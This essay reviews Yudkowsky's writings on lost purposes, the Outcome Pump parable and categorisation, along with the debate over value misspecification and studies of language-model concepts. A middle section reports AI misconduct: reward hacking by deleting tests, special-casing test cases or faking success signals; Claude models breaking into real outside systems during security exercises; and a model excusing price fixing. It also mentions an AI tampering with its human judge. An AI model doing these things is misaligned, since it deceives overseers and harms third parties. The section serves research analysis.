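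People rarely lose track of a plan they made themselves. *Lost Purposes* describes what happens when many people each carry out part of a plan. It compares this to paying someone for each car door they open, whether or not anyone reaches the supermarket. One Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making many tiny shoes, and another counted cut leather as finished shoes. Their superiors didn't look closely because they wanted to report success too. Yudkowsky also blames compulsory tests for how little science American schools teach, citing a San Francisco Bay Area survey in which 80% of primary teachers reported spending less than an hour a week on it.

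He attributes this to what each person in the chain can measure. Politicians need results before the next election and officials need figures this year, while the children who use the education can't vote or pay. The survey doesn't show that the tests caused the neglect, and the shoe stories are anecdotes. But economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

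### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky argues separately that values are complicated. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes a specified outcome happen by whatever path is physically available. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads.

The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. Suppose it is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. Half of all flips come up heads, but only 1% of those survive, which is 0.5% of the total. The other half come up tails and 99% of those survive, which is 49.5%. In the remaining cases time resets and the coin flips again with the same odds. The flip that finally stands is therefore 99 times as likely to be tails. In general,

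final odds = original odds × ratio of the chances of surviving a reset

This lets a user ask for as much of something as possible without knowing the limit. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that spits out money, with a 99.999999% chance of a reset if it produces $10 and a 99.99999% chance if it produces $100. The $100 outcome is ten times as likely to avoid a reset, so its odds relative to the $10 outcome rise tenfold.

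The user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. The pump can't take instructions in English, but it has scanners, so the user holds up a photograph of her and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

The formula shows why the pump might produce an explosion rather than a rescue. Suppose firefighters were originally a thousand times as likely to carry her out as the gas main was to explode. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if its chance of surviving a reset is more than a thousand times that of the rescue. A weak pump would probably have brought the firefighters, while a strong one favours whatever scores highest, even if it was very unlikely to begin with.

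The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that makes a reset almost certain when pressed. This leaves outcomes the user can accept, but also outcomes in which the user never gets to press the button, such as one where a flaming beam falls on them just as they reach for it.

The user could forbid outcomes that scatter the building, but then the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky imagines a longer wish that also rules out the walls crumbling and a rescue worker bringing out her body after the fire ends. Each patch records one judgement the user made by imagining an outcome and disliking it. Recording every such judgement would take a giant table, like the ones in the calculators of "Artificial Addition".

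The judgements also cover far more than whether she survives. The user doesn't want her to be burnt or terrified. They would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. They might hesitate if saving her meant the death of a convicted murderer or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Yudkowsky says that a complete description of such judgements would be finite but not small, and concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A genie is safe only if it already judges as the wisher does, in which case the wisher doesn't need to make a wish.

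The story makes a good case that nobody can define a rescue by distances and positions, but a weaker one that safety requires an entire morality. Some alignment researchers think an AI could be safe even with long-term aims quite different from ours, if it reliably refused certain kinds of action, such as seizing control from people. Yudkowsky would probably answer that a rule against seizing control would have gaps like any other rule. How much those gaps matter depends on how hard the system searches for them, as with the pump.

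### Why the terrible plan does not come to mind

A person asked to get someone's mother out of a fire would never think of blowing up the building. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* explains this by how brains search for plans. It never occurs to a tribe running out of food to hop everywhere on one leg or chew off its own toes. Considering such options would waste time, so a brain goes almost directly to those its owner would rank highly. That ranking depends on who or what is searching, so a different optimization process will find different options first.

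Some biologists wrongly expected foxes to limit their own breeding. They preferred restraint themselves, then found reasons why evolution should favor it too. Yudkowsky suspects that this habit comes from tribal politics, where it helped to convince others that your plan served their goals. It fails with natural selection, which has no mind to persuade.

*Humans in Funny Suits* is named after science-fiction fans' term for aliens who think like late-twentieth-century English-speaking humans. People predict one another by using their own brains as a model, so to guess what an angry person will do, you imagine being angry. This works because human brains are built alike, and our ancestors never had to predict in detail any mind that was very different. This method doesn't help you predict a mind whose emotions you have never felt, or a process that has no emotions.

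Language models complicate this argument because they learn from human writing and give advice about a burning building much like a person's. In that respect they are closer to humans in funny suits than to the aliens Yudkowsky had in mind. But similar answers can come from different processes, as with the model that added numbers one way and then described the method taught in school.

### What language models changed

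In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 had made part of the alignment problem look easier than MIRI had said. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, but his argument was about what MIRI called value identification, which means finding a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones and could serve as a machine's goal. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or not reveal them. GPT-4 produces readable judgements of whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought these were close to an average person's.

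Barnett quoted Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI. Barnett concluded that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because programmers can't write them out.

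In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to the essay on wishes, complaining that people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected AI to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the essay is about "the algorithmic complexity of human values", which bears on what one must get a superintelligence to *want*. Elsewhere he has compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which don't address the reason the machine can't work.

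Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of the mistake. He accepted the parable's limited point but disputed its role in the wider argument that alignment is hard. The 2007 texts give each of them some support. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it can't illustrate an AI that misunderstands a request. But in *Lost Purposes*, posted the next day, Yudkowsky criticises people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI" and keep patching their wishes. He evidently thought then that stating the wish was part of the problem.

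A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but agreed with one reviewer, Seth Herd, that the post was "important but not well executed". He restated the argument more simply, saying that around 2015 many people expected an AI to carry a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. Herd thought Barnett's confrontational tone had probably kept the discussion from making progress. Another reviewer thought the whole community had changed its mind since 2007, and doubted Yudkowsky's claim that the essay was not a parable about AI.

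Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether a system can predict human judgements, whether those judgements can serve as a target that withstands strong optimization, and whether the system will pursue that target. Barnett and Yudkowsky agree on the first, and language models now predict human judgements well in ordinary cases.

Barnett argues that programmers no longer have to write out human values, because a short instruction to ask GPT-4 is enough. One critic replied that an instruction to phone a stranger and ask would be just as short. Others answered that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a model can be built into the system and judge every decision.

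A more serious worry is that GPT-4 learned to give answers that people approve of. A powerful optimizer searching for whatever GPT-4 rates highest might find something that GPT-4 rates highly by mistake, as the pump found the explosion. Yudkowsky adds that any judge has to exist physically, so an AI could interfere with it, for example by drugging a person who presses a button to signal approval. Barnett expects supervisors to keep control, because checking a plan is usually easier than devising one and because tools without goals of their own can help. Neither side can yet test its view on a system far more capable than its supervisors.

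The complexity of human values may matter less than Yudkowsky suggests to whether an AI will pursue them. If developers had no influence over an AI's goals, the chance of it getting values that take N bits to specify would be about 1 in 2ᴺ. Even a simple goal of 100 bits would have only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of arising by luck. If developers do have influence, complexity need not stop them, since training already produces networks that compute very complicated functions. The disagreement is then about whether developers can make an AI act on the judgements it has learned.

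### Models that exploit the task

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines reward hacking as earning high reward without completing the intended task. To train a coding model, developers often take a real software project, set it back to before someone fixed a bug, and reward the model if its own fix passes hidden tests. Passing the tests is a stand-in for working software, just as distance from the building was a stand-in for a rescue. A model can sometimes earn the reward by deleting tests, by writing code that handles only the test cases, or by exiting early with a signal that reports success. It may also find the original fix, because developers usually copy the whole project before setting it back.

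Training on rewards appears to encourage this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks. One of them, R1-Zero, had gone through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. It exploited flaws at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other model, V3. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence of a link. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls it suggestive, which seems fairer for a single pair of models. The survey also warns against combining rates from different tests, or concluding from them that larger models cheat more.

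Some models do this without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned a set of simple grid puzzles into text. Leading models scored well on the visible reward but worse on safety objectives that the reward left out. This is good evidence that incomplete rewards still mislead capable systems, but weaker evidence about the models' goals, since a model may fail to meet an objective simply because nobody told it about it.

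Anthropic's own models offer clearer cases of AI systems that knew better than to act as they did. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) examined why Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The instructions did not specify which systems were in bounds.

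These failures resemble the wish in the burning building, because the models pursued a narrow task at the expense of things nobody had thought to mention. Barnett can still be right that models usually do what their users mean. But Anthropic also describes a business test in which Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. It could state the relevant judgement, as Barnett's argument requires, but did not act on it.

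## How words sort things, and how they mislead

"A Human's Guide to Words", the last and longest of the three sequences, is about how people sort things under words and then draw conclusions from the sorting. It opens with two parables. In *The Parable of the Dagger*, adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan, a king shows a jester two boxes. One holds the key to the jester's chains, and the other holds a dagger to kill him with. The first inscription reads "Either both inscriptions are true, or both inscriptions are false." The second reads "This box contains the key." The jester reasons that if the first is true, the second must be true as well. If the first is false, exactly one is true, so it must be the second. He opens the second box and finds the dagger.

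The jester had assumed that each inscription was either true or false. With the dagger in the second box, the second inscription is false, and the first is false if it is true and true if it is false. The king could still write it on a box. Readers of *The Parable of the Dagger* on LessWrong argued about whether the king had lied.

In *The Parable of Hemlock*, a student of philosophy is certain that Socrates will die of the poison because all men are mortal by definition. When Socrates survives, the student concludes with equal certainty that he is not a man. But if mortality is part of the definition, nobody can know that Socrates is human until he has died, so the definition can't help to predict his death. The syllogism would be just as valid in a world where hemlock was harmless. A useful prediction about the world has to come from experience. Socrates wears clothes and talks, and the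 last thirty such creatures to drink hemlock soon collapsed, so we can guess, without being certain, that he will too.

### Clusters and typical birds

The guess works because properties tend to occur together. Yudkowsky illustrates this with thingspace, an imagined space with one dimension for each property, where every object is a point and similar objects lie close together. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight groups near the centre of a large cluster of birds, with eagles and falcons nearby and penguins and ostriches farther out. The cluster exists even if no list of properties fits every bird and nothing else.

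On this view, a definition is a hint for finding a cluster of similar things. Plato's Academy is said to have defined a human as a "featherless biped". Diogenes then produced a plucked chicken, and the Platonists added "with broad nails". *Similarity Clusters* points out that nobody mistook the chicken for a human. Anyone who has used the hint to find some humans can see that they have much else in common, most of which the chicken lacks.

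The psychology behind this dates from the 1970s, when Eleanor Rosch's research showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. Rosch and Mervis complained that most earlier work had treated membership as all or nothing. *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity* recounts that people are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. The psychologist Lance Rips also found that people thought a disease more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins. Yudkowsky attributes this to people judging the risk by similarity and feeling that a duck is more like a robin than a robin is like a duck.

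Another result suggests that typicality itself matters. In *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, people estimated that 32% of geese had a disease when told that sparrows had it, and 17% when told that eagles had it. Sparrows and eagles are about equally similar to geese, but sparrows are more typical birds. In *Category-based Induction*, the psychologist James Hampton found that people also extend a property more readily *to* a typical kind. That effect alone would make people infer more readily from ducks to robins than from robins to ducks. They do the opposite, so the typicality of the animal known to be ill must count for more.

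Similarity doesn't fully explain how people categorize things either. Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* defends the view that many everyday concepts are built around similarity clusters, but describes a "rationalist backlash" against it. The critics, who came to include Rips, argued that people also sort things by rules and by theories about what makes a thing the kind it is. Philosophers have complained that they had written about cluster concepts for decades before Yudkowsky renamed them, and that nobody could construct a thingspace even for robins. Both complaints are fair, but Yudkowsky uses thingspace mainly as a picture, which makes the later essays easier to follow.

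### Bleggs and rubes

*Disguised Queries* is set in a factory where a new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. Blue eggs, called bleggs, go in one bin, and red cubes, called rubes, go in another. Bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg arrives. By definition it isn't a blegg, but it is furred, flexible and opaque, so the worker takes it for an oddly coloured blegg.

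The factory sorts the objects because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, but metal content doesn't settle what a blegg really is. Of the ordinary-looking bleggs, 2% contain palladium and so belong in the rube bin, yet nearly all of these glow in the dark, the same proportion as among other bleggs. It makes sense to treat such an object as a rube when choosing a bin and as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow. "Is it a blegg?" stands in for a question like one of these, and there would otherwise be no reason to ask it.

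In *Neural Categories* Yudkowsky compares two simple networks that could do this job using colour, shape, texture, glow and metal content. In Network 1, every property links directly to every other, and no part of the network represents "blegg". Links between properties that often occur together grow stronger. When the network receives a furred, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, signals pass back and forth until the network settles on predicting that the object glows and contains vanadium.

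Network 2 has a central node for the category, and each property links only to that node. Signals from the observed properties meet at the centre and go back out to the unobserved ones, so the answer comes in one step. Five properties need ten links in Network 1 and five in Network 2. With a hundred properties, the numbers are 4,950 and 100. Network 1 can also take a long time to settle, and it may count the same evidence twice, because expecting a glow strengthens the expectation of vanadium, which strengthens the expectation of a glow.

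The extra links let Network 1 represent some patterns that Network 2 can't easily represent. For example, if red objects never glow but red *furred* objects are otherwise like bleggs, Network 1 can use a strong negative link between red and glowing. Neither network can easily represent a case where sea-blue colour and a round shape each indicate vanadium on their own but indicate palladium together. Yudkowsky says that neither network is biologically realistic, but guesses that the brain is closer to the second because that design is fast and needs few resources.

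### The question that remains

Suppose the worker has now checked every property and found that the object is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark, and contains palladium. In Network 1 nothing is left to find out, but in Network 2 the central node can still be more or less active even though every property is fixed. *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* proposes that someone whose brain worked like Network 2 would go on wondering whether the object is *really* a blegg. People experience this as an unanswered question about the object rather than a fact about their brains, just as someone looking at a green cup sees a green cup and not a picture made by the visual cortex.

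Yudkowsky uses this to explain the old argument about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Both sides agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything. Vibrations and hearing usually occur together, so one word covers both. When one occurs without the other, the question of whether there was a sound still seems to need a yes or no answer. Similarly, people argued about whether Pluto was a planet even though they knew its orbit, shape and mass.

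The explanation is plausible, but the essay cites no experiment for it. A person might also keep arguing because something practical depends on the label, such as a legal right or the contents of a textbook. Yudkowsky would call that another disguised query. He would often be right, but then fewer arguments about words need a dangling node to explain them.

His first remedy, in *Taboo Your Words*, is to argue without the disputed word, as in the party game Taboo, where players must describe a word without using it or certain related words. Albert says the tree makes a sound and Barry says it doesn't. When neither may say "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations, Barry says it causes no experience of hearing, and they find that they agree. If they had been disputing whether Socrates was "human", the same exercise might have shown that one expected him to survive the hemlock and the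 other didn't. The exercise can also expose a disagreement hidden by a shared word. Yudkowsky guessed that most futurists would agree that "artificial intelligence" was coming within thirty years, but would disagree once they had to say what they expected to see.

*Replace the Symbol with the Substance* extends this to a person's own aims. A student who goes to school for an education may not notice that they are learning nothing, because sitting in a classroom counts as "getting an education". Without that phrase, the student has to describe what happens in the classroom. Yudkowsky connects this to the leaky generalizations of the previous sequence, since a category that only roughly matches a goal can replace the goal. He also warns that inventing a new word for the old idea would defeat the exercise.

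The philosopher David Chalmers independently described a similar test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). To find out whether a dispute is only about words, the parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence they still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. Chalmers also suggests splitting the term in two, so that people arguing about free will could ask separately about "free will₁" and "free will₂".

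Chalmers thinks the test may eventually reach concepts that can't be put in simpler words, which he calls bedrock. For example, two people can agree on all the consequences of an action and still disagree about whether someone *ought* to do it, and they may have no simpler words for the disagreement. Yudkowsky expects further rounds of the game to lead to observations and mechanisms, and treats the ability to describe something without its usual name as a measure of understanding. If Chalmers is right, someone can fail at the game without having misunderstood anything.

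### What a word promises

So far a word looks mostly like a source of trouble. The next essays explain with information theory why words are worth having. Entropy measures uncertainty by the average number of yes-or-no questions an efficient questioner needs to find out what state a system is in:

H(S) = −Σ P(Sᵢ) log₂ P(Sᵢ), added up over all states Sᵢ

*Entropy, and Short Codes* describes a system with four states whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If each state had a two-digit code, identifying the state would always take two yes-or-no questions. With the codes 1, 01, 001 and 000, it takes one question half the time, two a quarter of the time and three otherwise. The average is 1.75, which is the system's entropy. It is lower than two because the most common state has the shortest code. Languages follow a similar pattern. "Chair" is shorter than "recliner" or "furniture", and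 people say it more often.

Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* defines it as

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. The factory makes a good example. Suppose half the objects are blue and half red, and that colour is a 98% reliable guide to the metal in both cases. Colour alone has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does metal. There are four combinations: blue with vanadium (49%), red with palladium (49%), blue with palladium (1%) and red with vanadium (1%). Their joint entropy is

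−2 × 0.49 × log₂ 0.49 − 2 × 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 1.009 + 0.133 = 1.142 bits

Colour therefore carries 1 + 1 − 1.142 ≈ 0.86 bits about the metal, out of a possible 1. If colour and metal were unrelated, each combination would have a 25% probability, the joint entropy would be 2 bits, and colour would carry no information about the metal.

A word is useful when the properties it groups together help predict one another or something else. Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair. If green eyes are no more common among black-haired people than among others, and wiggins have nothing else in common, the word neither saves effort nor supports any inference. He thinks that defining a word implies a promise that it will do one or the other, and he calls a word that does neither "a lie".

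*Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* describes the structure that makes a category most useful. Two properties are conditionally independent if, once you know the category, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Glow and metal are like this in the factory. Overall, a glow is good evidence of vanadium, but among bleggs, those with palladium glow as often as the others. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that all properties behave this way:

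P(category | properties) ∝ P(category) × P(property 1 | category) × P(property 2 | category) × …

Network 2 makes the same assumption, because its properties affect one another only through the centre. If blue favours vanadium by 49 to 1 and fur does too, multiplying them gives odds of 2,401 to 1. Yet 98% of the factory's objects that are blue, furred and otherwise typical bleggs contain vanadium, which is still only 49 to 1. Colour and fur aren't independent given the metal, so a classifier with "vanadium" at its centre would be far too confident. A classifier with "blegg" at its centre and metal as one more property avoids this mistake. *[SEQ RERUN] Conditional Independence and Naive Bayes* summarises the warning that people also use categories to infer properties that don't have this structure.

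### More concepts than anyone could consider

The number of possible categories is enormous. Two yes-or-no properties allow four kinds of object. In machine learning, a concept classifies each kind as in or out, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible concepts. Forty such properties allow 2⁴⁰ kinds of object, about a trillion, and 2^(2⁴⁰) concepts. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that a learner willing to consider all of them would have to see every kind of object, because among the concepts that fit everything seen so far, some include any given unseen kind and others exclude it.

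A learner can succeed if it considers only simple concepts. If a concept can only require, forbid or ignore each of the 40 properties, there are 3⁴⁰ possible concepts, or about 2⁶³. If each example rules out half of those remaining, 64 examples are enough. But the learner can never find a concept outside this set, such as "sunny or warm". Yudkowsky concludes that learning is mostly a matter of excluding concepts from consideration, and that good categories have *simple* boundaries around dense parts of thingspace.

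### Conclusions that a label brings with it

Several of the shorter essays describe what happens once a category exists. In "Sneaking in Connotations", people associate "wiggins" with crime, although the dictionary defines the word only by eye and hair color. A speaker can use the dictionary to prove that someone is a wiggin and leave the listener to infer the criminality. "Arguing 'By Definition'" says that people use this phrase mostly when the conclusion they want isn't in the definition. For example, people who insist that atheism is a religion want to establish more than that atheists have beliefs about God. According to "Categorizing Has Consequences", having a category encourages people to look for differences between those inside and outside it, as with the popular belief in Japan that blood type shapes personality.

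"Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles" asks the reader to picture a triangular light bulb. Most people can, though they have never seen one, because the words call up images that the mind can combine. The image matters, and a different word could have called it up. "Variable Question Fallacies" warns that people can use the same words to ask different questions on different occasions. If Albert argues that an unheard falling tree made a sound because every falling tree he ever heard did, he has answered a question about vibrations, but Barry was asking about something else.

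### Who decides where the boundary goes

Yudkowsky's "Where to Draw the Boundary?" (2008) argues that a definition can be wrong. If someone defines "fish" as a list containing salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout, Yudkowsky says that dolphins don't belong on it, even if the person insists that a list is just a list. The final essay, "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong", defends its title on similar grounds.

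Readers asked whether prediction is a word's only purpose. One imagined a vanadium collector who could carry only small rocks. "Sparg" would be a handy name for a small rock containing vanadium, even if size and vanadium were unrelated. One answer was that spargs do have something else in common, since they all end up at the collector's workshop. Another reader held that people may have a word for any reason they like.

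The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the second line much further in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagined telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a fish, and Solomon replying that his people group animals by where they live and who hunts them. Solomon has made no factual mistake, because he knows as much about whales as he needs to. Alexander argued that categories, like national borders, can be drawn to suit human purposes, including kindness. He applied this to transgender people, arguing that classing them by the gender they identify with contradicts no fact and can do them a great deal of good.

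Zack M. Davis, a writer on LessWrong, replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that this abandons what the sequence had taught. Davis accepts that purposes determine which properties are worth predicting, but argues that once those properties are chosen, some boundaries predict them better than others, and moving a boundary for a reason other than prediction makes the predictions worse. *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) extends the argument by distinguishing between wanting a map to be accurate about the places you care about and wanting it to look a certain way. A speaker who chooses categories to make the map look a certain way benefits from the listener's worse predictions.

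In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that insisting on one meaning for a word is not a defence of truth when that meaning is explicitly in question. Davis thought this contradicted the 2008 essays. In 2020 Yudkowsky clarified on Facebook that he did not think all ways of drawing categories were equally good.

Davis is right that moving a boundary can reduce accuracy, and Alexander's comparison with borders makes that easy to overlook. But Davis doesn't show that the loss always outweighs the benefit, and deception requires someone to be misled. If speaker and listener both know how a word is used, they can ask about any property separately, as in the game of Taboo. Davis could reply that people who hear a label tend to infer the usual properties anyway, as in Network 2. Experiments would be needed to find out how strongly they do so, and for which words.

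### Categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether systems that learn from text alone form the same clusters as people. The study used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, in effect a point in a space. The researchers grouped these points automatically in more than 40 models and scored how closely the groups matched the human categories, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical.

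Every model beat chance, with an average score of about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Older methods that give each word one fixed position did nearly as well as recent models. These results support Yudkowsky's view that a learner can find clusters without definitions. They are weaker evidence that the clusters exist independently of us, because people who already had the categories wrote the training text.

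The models did much worse on typicality. If a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, we might expect the point for "robin" to lie closer to the point for "bird". The correlation between closeness and human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best were worse at typicality than the input layer. The test used the positions of words inside the model, so a model might still rank birds sensibly if asked. The test also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose internal representations the researchers couldn't access.

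Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. They scored each grouping by the information needed to specify it plus the spread of points within each group, and the models' groups always scored better than the human categories. But the method that formed the models' groups minimises that spread, measured in the model's own space, which gave those groups a large advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The efficiency score also did not correlate significantly with the models' scores on a general knowledge test.
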